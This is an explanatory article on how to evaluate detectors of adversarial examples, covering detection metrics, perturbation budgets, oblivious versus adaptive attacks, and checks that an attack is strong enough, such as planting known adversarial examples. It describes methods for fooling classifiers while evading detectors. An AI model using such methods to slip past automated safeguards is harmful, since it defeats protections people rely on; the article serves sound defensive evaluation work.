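# Which attacks to report when testing detectors of adversarial examples

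## Background: detectors, attack success and the four possible outcomes

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "frog" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A detector is a program that inspects each input and tries to flag the altered ones before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Researchers test a detector by attacking a set of inputs and counting how many of the altered inputs it flags. The count depends heavily on which attacks they include, and on whether they also include attempts that failed to fool the classifier.

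Most of this research uses images, often from one of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a large set of photographs in many classes).

### Attacks and budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an input x that the classifier correctly puts in class c. An altered input z is an adversarial example if the classifier puts it in a different class and the distance between x and z is at most ε.

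The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it must be stated with a measure of distance. Under the L∞ measure, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value; under L2, it is the Euclidean distance over all pixels; under L0, it is the number of pixels changed. A common L∞ budget for colour images is 8/255, which lets every value on a scale from 0 to 255 change by up to 8. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the change should not alter what the picture shows, which is harder to measure.

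An untargeted attack aims at any wrong class, a targeted attack at one particular wrong class. Six attacks come up again and again.

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step: it moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.
- **BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps and trims the result back inside the budget after each one.
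- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure from a random starting point within the budget, often with several restarts.
- **C&W**, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, with an optional margin of confidence.
- **DeepFool** also looks for a minimal change, by treating the classifier's boundary as flat nearby and stepping towards it repeatedly.
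- **AutoAttack**, Croce and Hein's own contribution, runs four attacks in one package with no settings to tune: two self-adjusting versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds.

FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack search within a fixed perturbation budget and can fail to find an adversarial example. C&W and DeepFool in their usual form have no such limit, so a well-run search nearly always finds one, and the informative figure is the size of the perturbation it needed. An attack setting is one attack method with fixed parameters, run against one model on one dataset, so PGD at 8/255 and PGD at 16/255 are two settings.

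The word "adversarial" has been ambiguous almost from the start. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which introduced BIM, warned that none of the methods it described guarantees a misclassification, but it called every generated image adversarial. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) instead defined an adversarial example as a misclassified input, so it needed another term, "failed adversarial example", for an altered input that the classifier still gets right. In a targeted attack, an image assigned to a wrong class other than the intended one also counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that fool the classifier, regardless of whether a detector flags them.

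Some studies compute an attack's success rate as one minus the classifier's accuracy on attacked data. If the test set includes images the classifier already got wrong, those count as successes too. An attack that changes nothing would then have an 11% success rate against a classifier with 89% accuracy on clean images. The usual remedy is to attack only correctly classified images.

### How a detection test runs

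Xu and colleagues' detector, for example, runs the classifier twice, once on the original image and once on a simplified copy with fewer colours or some smoothing. Its score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. An image with a high score has probably been attacked, because clean images cluster near 0 and attacked ones near 2.

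To test a detector, researchers attack a set of clean images and compute the detector's score for both the clean and the attacked versions. They choose a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it. They decided against using the threshold with the best overall accuracy because most real inputs are harmless and a detector with many false alarms would be useless.

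Current work mostly does the same. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, separately for each predicted class. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text together, aims to flag 2% of clean inputs. The actual rate can differ from the target. Xu and colleagues' threshold was set to flag 5% of clean images, but it flagged 8.33% of new clean ImageNet images.

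At a given threshold, a detector's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true positive rate is close to meaningless without the matching false positive rate.

To get away from any one threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that appears when one plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It has a simple reading. If S is the detector's score, x′ a random attacked input and x a random clean one, then

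AUROC = P(S(x′) > S(x)),

with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM for one detector on one CIFAR-10 classifier, which means that a PGD image outscores a clean image about 98 times in 100 and an FGSM image 88 times.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Against a C&W-style attack on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector has an AUROC of about 0.65, which suggests modest skill. But at the threshold that flags 5% of clean images, it flags only 2.7% of the attacked ones, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch. A deployed detector has to run at some threshold, usually a strict one, so it's worth having both the AUROC and the detection rate at such a threshold.

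### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores the detector. An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. Results can differ greatly between the two. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten published detection methods against both kinds of attack. One method, a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial inputs, caught 98.5% of oblivious C&W attacks on MNIST. The same attack run directly on the retrained model succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

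Vashagh and Razavi-Far found similar results nine years later with simple detectors based on the classifier's confidence. Under direct attack on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell below 0.03, far enough under 0.5 to show that the detectors scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concluded that testing against oblivious attacks alone is "of very limited utility". Much of the literature still reports results for oblivious attacks, so anyone reading a detection rate should first check which kind of attack produced it.

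### Four outcomes for one attacked input

"The share of attacked inputs that the detector flags" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether failed adversarial examples count as attacked inputs. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) divides the detected adversarial inputs by "all adversarial" inputs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, divides by only the successful ones. The two definitions can give very different percentages for the same detector.

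Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack fools the classifier on 600 of them, and the detector flags 480 of those. The attack fails on the other 400, and the detector flags 80 of those.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Classifier still right | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

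The attack success rate is 600/1,000, or 60%. Three quite different scores for the detector come out of the same table:

- The **success-only detection rate** is 480/600 = 80%.
- The **all-attempts detection rate** is 560/1,000 = 56%.
- The **undetected success rate** is 120/1,000 = 12%.

Write s for the attack success rate, d₁ for the detection rate on successes (0.8 here) and d₀ for the detection rate on failures (80/400, or 0.2). Then

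all-attempts detection rate = s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₀ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

undetected success rate = s·(1 − d₁) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The all-attempts rate is an average of d₁ and d₀, weighted by how often the attack succeeds and fails. With d₁ and d₀ fixed, a weaker attack moves the rate towards 20% and a stronger one towards 80%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Such a wide gap between d₁ and d₀ is realistic, since on CIFAR-10 Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 84.5% of successful attacks, 22.2% of failed attacks and 4.9% of clean images.

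The undetected success rate is the one an attacker would care about, since it counts the images that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) proposed it because a detector does not need to catch an attack that failed. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) uses the product form above, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the attack success rate. In the example, 60% of the attacked images fool the classifier, and 12% also evade the detector.

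None of the three scores includes false alarms. If the 1,000 attacked images were mixed with 999,000 clean ones, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would raise 49,950 false alarms in addition to the 560 justified ones.

### Two ways to leave attacks out

Researchers can also drop failed inputs within an attack setting. The researcher keeps the 600 images on which the attack worked, discards the 400 on which it failed, and reports 80% instead of the 56% that all the images would have given. Vashagh and Razavi-Far drop failed inputs in this way, keeping 1,000 successful examples in each evaluation. This matters little for their results because at least 96% of their attacks succeeded.

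Some studies omit whole attack settings with low success rates as impractical, which amounts to imposing a minimum success rate. A 70% cut-off would remove the setting in the table from the paper, along with the 120 images that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. A 50% cut-off would keep the setting, but the researcher would still have to decide what to do about the 400 failures.

Papers often say "we consider only successful attacks" without making clear whether they dropped failed inputs or whole settings. If a paper drops failed inputs but reports the attack success rate, readers can multiply that rate by the fraction of successful attacks the detector missed to get the undetected success rate. Without the attack success rate, a detection rate of 80% on successful attacks is compatible with an undetected success rate anywhere from just above 0 to 20%. *GraphRectify* (2026) avoids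 this problem by reporting the classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs next to the detector's AUROC. If a paper drops whole settings, readers cannot recover the missing results from the published numbers.

### Why an attack setting may rarely succeed

One reason an attack fails is that its budget is too small. Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that was right on 98.7% of clean digits. Under FGSM, it was still right on 77% with a budget of 32 (on the 255-step scale), but on only 8.6% with a budget of 80. A larger budget also makes the change easier for people to see. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM at the top of their range made ImageNet photographs unrecognisable to humans, and they kept later experiments to budgets of 16 or less.

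The 77% reflects the choice of attack as well as the budget. On the same digits with the same budget of 32, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19%, so successful adversarial examples existed within the budget and FGSM's single step mostly missed them. A badly chosen or badly run attack is therefore another cause of low success, and apparently a common one. When Croce and Hein ran their attacks on more than 50 published classifiers, they got lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case.

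The attack success rate can also be low because the classifier is hard to fool. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on PGD examples. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, so the attacks succeeded about 11% of the time on MNIST. FGSM at a budget of 32 succeeded about 23% of the time against Aldahdooh and colleagues' ordinary classifier. A minimum success rate of 25% would remove both settings, although only the FGSM rate is low because the attack is poor.

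## Ruling out impractical attacks by visibility, cost and attacker knowledge

Most studies exclude some attacks before computing any success rates, because the attack changes the picture too much, takes too long or needs information that an attacker wouldn't have. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues point out that an unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the classifier's stored weights or alter a photograph until it shows something else, and nobody expects a detector of adversarial examples to stop that. They want anyone who proposes a defence to first write down a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, it's unclear what result would count against the defence.

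A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the results can use it to exclude exactly the attacks that the detector missed.

### What the perturbation budget is for

The budget limits how much an attacker can change an input, so that the right answer stays the same. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected to budgets too large to serve this purpose. DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, used L∞ budgets of up to 0.6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey by moving every pixel to 0.5. With 0.6, an attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint version of any other image.

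The size of a reasonable budget depends on the dataset. For MNIST, many papers accept 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255. The pixels in these digits are mostly close to pure black or pure white, so a shift of 0.3 usually leaves them on the same side of mid-grey and the digit stays legible. Colour photographs don't have this margin, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST figure. That limit goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who designed their CIFAR-10 defence for changes of up to 0.031. Later researchers mostly kept it, presumably to compare their results with earlier ones. In 2019 Carlini criticised DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 as three and six times what people typically studied. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) still describes 8/255 as the typical choice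 for papers that test a single budget.

### Whether people notice

Redgrave and Czajka also tested whether people can see changes of this size. They showed 330 participants, recruited online, 50 pictures of birds, each 224 pixels square. The set consisted of ten original photographs and four attacked copies of each, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Beforehand, participants saw a clean picture next to one altered at 8/255, then a second pair with a change of only 1/255, to show how hard the task could be. They then had to decide whether each picture had been altered.

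They identified more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255. They did poorly at the two smaller budgets and almost always missed the smallest changes. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an 8/255 image may be too easy to notice to count as a truly successful attack, and that small changes are the greater risk, especially when a human operator is watching. Another objection to 8/255 is that software detectors easily catch AutoAttack images of that size.

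The 80% is probably high for ordinary viewing, because participants knew they were looking for alterations, had seen an example of one, and saw the same bird several times. The pictures were also much larger than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, so the study doesn't directly show what people would notice in the small images for which 8/255 is the convention.

I'd also separate two purposes that a budget can serve, since 8/255 does well on one and badly on the other.

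An image of a bird altered with a budget of 8/255 still shows the same species, so a classifier that predicts another species is wrong. That budget is too large only if the attacker also has to hide the change from people.

How much a stricter visibility limit would rule out depends on the classifier. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at all four budgets against ordinary classifiers and against classifiers trained on PGD examples. Their accuracy figures imply the following attack success rates on images that the classifier got right to begin with:

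| Classifier | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 57% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | 8% | 16% | 33% | 62% |
| Birds, ordinary | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Birds, trained on PGD examples | 20% | 36% | 61% | 87% |

For the ordinary bird classifier, a limit of 1/255 would make almost no difference, because changes that people nearly always miss still fool it nearly every time. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the same limit cuts the success rate from 62% to 8%. A researcher who picked one budget after seeing the results could make that attack look serious or negligible, and a study with a minimum success rate might then drop it. Reporting several budgets, as Redgrave and Czajka do, avoids this problem.

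### What real attackers have to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that could be attacked only with changes nobody can see, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs software to miss the stream, but the viewers want that too and will put up with cropping or a large border. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. Malware has to keep working after it is changed, but nobody looks at it, so the changes don't have to be invisible. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, a favourite example in the literature, can knock the sign over.

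Some attackers have to avoid suspicion. For example, a person banned from a building might need to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard. But the disguise only has to look like a real face, not stay close to any particular photograph.

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that pixel distances measure visibility at all. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual measures. Two images at the same L2 distance from an original can also differ greatly in visual quality. A limit on pixel distance therefore rules out some changes that people wouldn't notice and allows some that they would.

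Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined test. They argue that a classifier that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That seems right, and it is a reason to take successful attacks within the budget seriously, but not to treat attacks outside it as harmless.

### Excluding images by eye

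Xu and colleagues left DeepFool out of their MNIST results because its images looked unrecognisable to humans. DeepFool is supposed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier, but they say it made large changes here because it assumes a flat decision boundary, which this classifier does not have. A better search might therefore have produced legible digits.

The exclusion looks fair, since an unrecognisable digit has no right label, and Xu and colleagues disclosed the omission and the reason for it. But they gave no numerical limit, and the attacks they kept were not subtle by every measure. The L0 version of C&W changed only about 5% of the pixels in a digit, but it changed some of those by almost the full range from black to white. DeepFool was also one of the harder attacks for their detector on the other datasets. The detector caught 77% of successful DeepFool images on CIFAR-10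 and 79% on ImageNet, compared with at least 98% and 91%, respectively, for the various C&W attacks. Without a detection rate for the distorted MNIST digits, readers can't tell whether including them would have lowered the detector's 98% score on that dataset. Xu and colleagues could have reported that rate and the size of the changes in one line.

A second limit in the same study, on how much the attack could change each pixel, had a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues tested their MNIST detector against an adaptive attack by Warren He and colleagues. Without this limit, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 68% of digits, but many of the altered digits were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.79. When Xu and colleagues clipped all changes to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

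The 0.3 limit is the customary budget for MNIST and wasn't invented to suit the result. But the attack searched for changes that were small under L2, and the limit on each pixel was applied only afterwards. Clipping an image to that limit can stop it from being adversarial even when a different adversarial example exists within the limit. Carlini made a similar complaint about DEEPSEC, which scored attacks under distance measures they hadn't been optimised for. The 1% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and a fair test would use an attack that searches within the 0.3 limit from the start.

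### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

For attacks that replace words, researchers usually measure the size of a change by the number of words replaced. This number is a poor guide to whether the label still fits, because changing one word can turn a good review into a bad one. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to judge reviews altered by nine published attacks. The attacks targeted classifiers that sort film and business reviews into positive and negative, and the researchers kept only altered reviews that had fooled the classifier. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews in mixed order, none longer than 50 words. For each review, participants chose a label and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

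Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class, and blame the attacks for this. That is too harsh, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the original reviews.

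Results also varied widely around this average. For BAE and CLARE, participants chose the dataset's label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning. For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, the figure was between 84% and 88%, with no statistically significant difference from the originals.

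Altered reviews could keep their label and still look unnatural. Participants suspected that a computer was involved in 60.33% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Even for FGA, the least suspicious attack, the figure was 46.5%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing text attacks are impractical where humans read the text. That may be true for a review site or a phishing email, but human suspicion would not protect an automatic filter if nobody reads the text.

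In a smaller check, the true label survived much more often. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who built a detector for altered text in *TextShield*, sampled 200 adversarial sentences and judged for themselves whether each kept its true label. Between 93.0% and 96.4% did, depending on the attack. Part of the gap arises because Shen and colleagues asked whether an attack had changed the label, while Dyrmishi's participants labelled each review from scratch and were right on only 88.78% of the originals. As a share of that 88.78%, their accuracy was 97% for TextFooler and 99% for IGA, at least as high as the 93.0% and 94.3% that Shen and colleagues found. For PWWS, another word-replacement attack, a gap remains, at 84% against 95.0%. The datasets also differed, and Shen and colleagues' included news articles sorted by topic, where a changed word is less likely to change the right answer.

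Researchers can reasonably remove texts that have lost their original label, since the classifier's new answer may be correct, but they should judge each text separately. Dropping all of BAE because of its 55.4% would also discard many reviews that people still read as intended. Researchers should also check the texts that the detector caught. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 altered texts, and half of the flagged texts and half of the missed ones have lost their label. Removing all the invalid texts leaves 40 flagged out of 50, so the detection rate is still 80%. If a researcher checks only the 20 misses and removes the ten invalid ones, the rate rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%.

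### Computing time and queries

Attacks differ widely in the time and memory they need. On a single graphics card, Xu and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for FGSM, 10 to 12 seconds for the L2 version of C&W and six to seven minutes for the L0 version. On ImageNet, the slowest attack took more than 16 minutes per image. Because some attacks were so slow, they used only 100 images from each dataset. They also left out JSMA, which alters a small number of influential pixels, on ImageNet because it needed more than their machine's 64 gigabytes of memory.

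The computing time an attacker needs can be quite different from what a tester needs. A tester has to attack hundreds of images to get a usable percentage, but someone trying to get malware past a filter may need only one success, and sixteen minutes is a short time to spend on that. Testers have good reason to run a slow attack on fewer images, but its slowness is a poor reason to call it impractical. Carlini and colleagues go further and tell evaluators to assume an attacker who will spend whatever time the best attack takes.

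A time limit can also exclude the attacks that matter most for testing a detector. The adaptive attack on Xu and colleagues' detector took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary C&W attack it was based on. A ten-second limit would have excluded this adaptive attack, which evades the detector, while keeping the ordinary attack, which wasn't designed to evade the detector.

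Gilmer and colleagues argue that attackers prefer the easiest method that works. Few people would compute a subtle pattern of stickers for a stop sign when they could put a bag over it. This can justify leaving out an attack that takes more effort, but only if the easier alternative is tested instead.

Limits on queries are easier to justify. An attacker without a copy of the classifier has to submit inputs and observe the answers, and the operator of an online service can restrict how many anyone submits. Such a limit mostly rules out attacks that use only the final label, since they need many more queries than attacks that use the classifier's confidence. Some attacks remain possible because they need few queries, though they make larger changes to the image. Others need none, because the attacker trains a substitute classifier, creates images that fool it and uses them against the real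 target. A study with a query limit should still include these transfer attacks.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are unreliable because papers on detection often use them differently from most of the literature. Usually, a white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, and a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the answers. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) instead defines a black-box attacker as one who has full access to the classifier, including its weights, but knows nothing about the detector. Its white-box attacker has full access to both. A reader who assumes the usual meaning of "black-box" would greatly underestimate the first attacker's strength against the classifier, and might not recognise it as an oblivious attacker.

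An attack labelled white-box can also turn out to be black-box. DEEPSEC described its tests as white-box, but it generated the adversarial examples on undefended models and then ran them against the defended ones. Carlini pointed out that this amounts to a black-box transfer attack with no queries. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether the attacker could access the classifier, the detector, the detector's alarm threshold and any random choices the detector makes.

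If we assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, we rule out every adaptive attack, and those are the attacks most likely to do harm. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this assumption. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner included oblivious attacks, which rely on this assumption, in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even against those. They now regret not saying so explicitly and ask others not to cite that work in support of the assumption.

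Oblivious tests can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if attackers settle on a method first and the defender can then study its output, because a fixed method produces inputs with a recognisable statistical pattern. Companies also deploy malware classifiers that they expect a determined attacker to beat, for instance to catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers. An oblivious test is informative about a detector with that job, but it becomes misleading when authors present the same score as protection against any attacker.

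Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input would meet both conditions. Xu and colleagues tried this with the filter that reduces MNIST digits to black and white, randomizing its cut-off instead of fixing it at 0.5. The adaptive attack's success rate, with no limit on the size of the changes, fell from 68% to 17%. When they let the attacker prepare for three different cut-offs at once, the rate rose to 46.5%, but the changes were larger and more conspicuous.

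## Checking whether a low success rate is the attack's fault

When a realistic attack setting rarely fools the classifier, researchers should find out whether the classifier is robust or the attack is poor before deciding whether to report the setting. If the classifier is robust, leaving the setting out hides a real result. If the attack is poor, a competent attacker would fool the classifier more often, possibly with images unlike any the detector has been tested on.

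### Comparing with published rates

The easiest check is to compare the success rate with what other people got using the same attack, model and budget. Carlini did this for the DEEPSEC platform. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while Carlini's re-implementation reached 66% on the same model. JSMA scored 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official code. BIM and PGD scored 75.6% and 82.4% in DEEPSEC, where earlier work had reported 100%. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in the platform and found at least one significant flaw in each. A reader who applied a 50% minimum success rate to DEEPSEC's figures would have dropped FGSM, although a correct version exceeds that minimum.

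Different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. An implementation scores 100% if it always matches the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. For APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the L1 measure (the sum of all pixel changes), while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART restarts the search five times by default instead of running it once, so it used up its 2,000 passes early.

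The original APGD code can do worse than another library's version. On ImageNet under L∞, its success rate was 39.1%, against 97% for AdvLib's version. A study should therefore name the library and its settings, since "APGD at 8/255" isn't enough to determine the result. Matching a published rate is also weak evidence that the attack ran properly if both studies used the same library.

### Raising the budget

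A budget of 0.6 allows every change that a budget of 0.2 allows, so a perfect attack can't do worse with the larger budget. In DEEPSEC, one MNIST attack succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2, so it must have missed adversarial examples at 0.6.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, found the same symptom: APGD's results on one network did not change steadily with the budget. On two other networks, the gradient was exactly zero. Most attacks need the gradient to determine how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The study traced the problem to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, on models that often gave their answers 100% confidence. Modifying the attack's objective avoided the problem.

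Researchers can also unintentionally guarantee that this check passes. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) reports, for each budget, the best result found at that budget or any smaller one. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could do, but it means the attack can never appear to do worse as the budget grows. The study also kept the separate PGD runs, and in 35 of 40 the attack's progress rose steadily with the budget. Researchers who pool results this way also need to keep the raw runs, because the fault can show up only there.

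An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should succeed every time, since it could replace the image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues treat any lower success rate as a sign that the evaluator applied the attack incorrectly. In the AttackBench comparison, the worst L∞ implementation on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of only 42.9% with no limit, though the cap on passes through the model may account for some of that.

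### Comparing stronger and weaker searches

Iterative attacks such as PGD should succeed more often than single-step FGSM. If they don't, the step size may be wrong or the code may have a bug. The attack may also need more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number to see whether the success rate rises.

An attack that uses the gradient should beat a gradient-free attack, which only submits images and observes the outputs. If the gradient-free attack does better, the defence is probably masking its gradient, so adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads towards them. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack works. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector, includes a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries to check for gradient masking.

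*DRIFT* (2025), a defence paper, checks the gradient directly. It nudges each image in ten random directions and compares the actual change in the classifier's error with the change the gradient predicts. The two were mostly close. That rules out a badly miscalculated gradient, but an attack that follows a correct gradient can still get stuck before it finds an adversarial example, so I'd also want the gradient-free comparison.

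### Repeating the run

DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and the results roughly followed a normal distribution. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, but the 66% from the re-implementation is almost five above it, so chance can't explain the gap.

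When results vary this much, a single run is an unreliable basis for deciding what to report. If the minimum success rate were 30%, this attack would fall below it in about one run in three. The difference between one run each of two attacks that vary this much would have a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the attack on one trained model doesn't show how results vary between models. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that a popular training method makes classifiers look more robust than they are in some training runs. Detection rates also vary. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Their detector caught 38.8% of successful PGD images on CIFAR-10 at the threshold meant to flag 5% of clean ones, with a standard deviation of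 5.6 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues suggested trying new attacks on models that someone has broken on purpose. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a systematic test. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

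1. Make many random copies of the image (usually 999) with changes inside the budget. Make one more copy at the edge of the budget, with each pixel changed by the full ε.
2. Run the original and all the copies through every layer of the classifier except the last. These layers stay as they were, so the new model keeps most of what made the defence hard to attack.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copy in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
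4. Run the defence's original attack on this new two-class model. The edge copy is within the budget and has a different class from the original, so at least one adversarial example exists.
5. Try 400 random changes as well. If they succeed about as often as the attack does, the test was too easy to be informative.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

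A detector complicates this because the attack has to both fool the classifier and avoid being flagged. In the regular version of the test, the researcher redraws the edge copy until the detector doesn't flag it, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. But if the detector flags almost nothing on this artificial task, an attack that ignores the detector could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted version. The researcher picks an edge copy that the detector flags and reverses the detector's output, so the attack has to find an image that fools the classifier and is flagged by the original detector. An attack has to pass both versions. If it passes only one, it is probably ignoring the detector.

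Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 evaluations failed. One of the detectors, by Yang and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, meaning that the original attack failed on 99% of images. That attack targeted only the classifier, and it scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut the robust accuracy to below 12%.

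The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence, which has no detector, scored 0.04. The evaluation code had allowed part of the network to change during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to about 1%.

Stronger attacks broke all 13 defences, so every original evaluation was flawed. The 11 out of 13 therefore measures how many flawed evaluations the test catches, not how common they are.

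In one of the two misses, the attack tried to move each image away from the class the classifier had predicted, even when that prediction was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't expose this because the altered model never makes mistakes on the original images. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

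Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists, and their developers have adopted a similar idea. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides 206 known counterexamples in 26 small models, and it exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included an updated version among its benchmarks.

### Indicators of attack failure

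Planting an example can show that an attack is too weak but gives little hint of why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look for the cause by monitoring the attack as it runs. Their six indicators apply to attacks that use gradients. In the table, "loss" is the number that the attack is meant to lower.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
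| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Part of the model has no usable gradient | Approximate that part when computing the gradient |
| Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | The model is random or very erratic | Average over many random variations |
| The final image fails, but an earlier one worked | The code returns the last image instead of the best | Return the best image |
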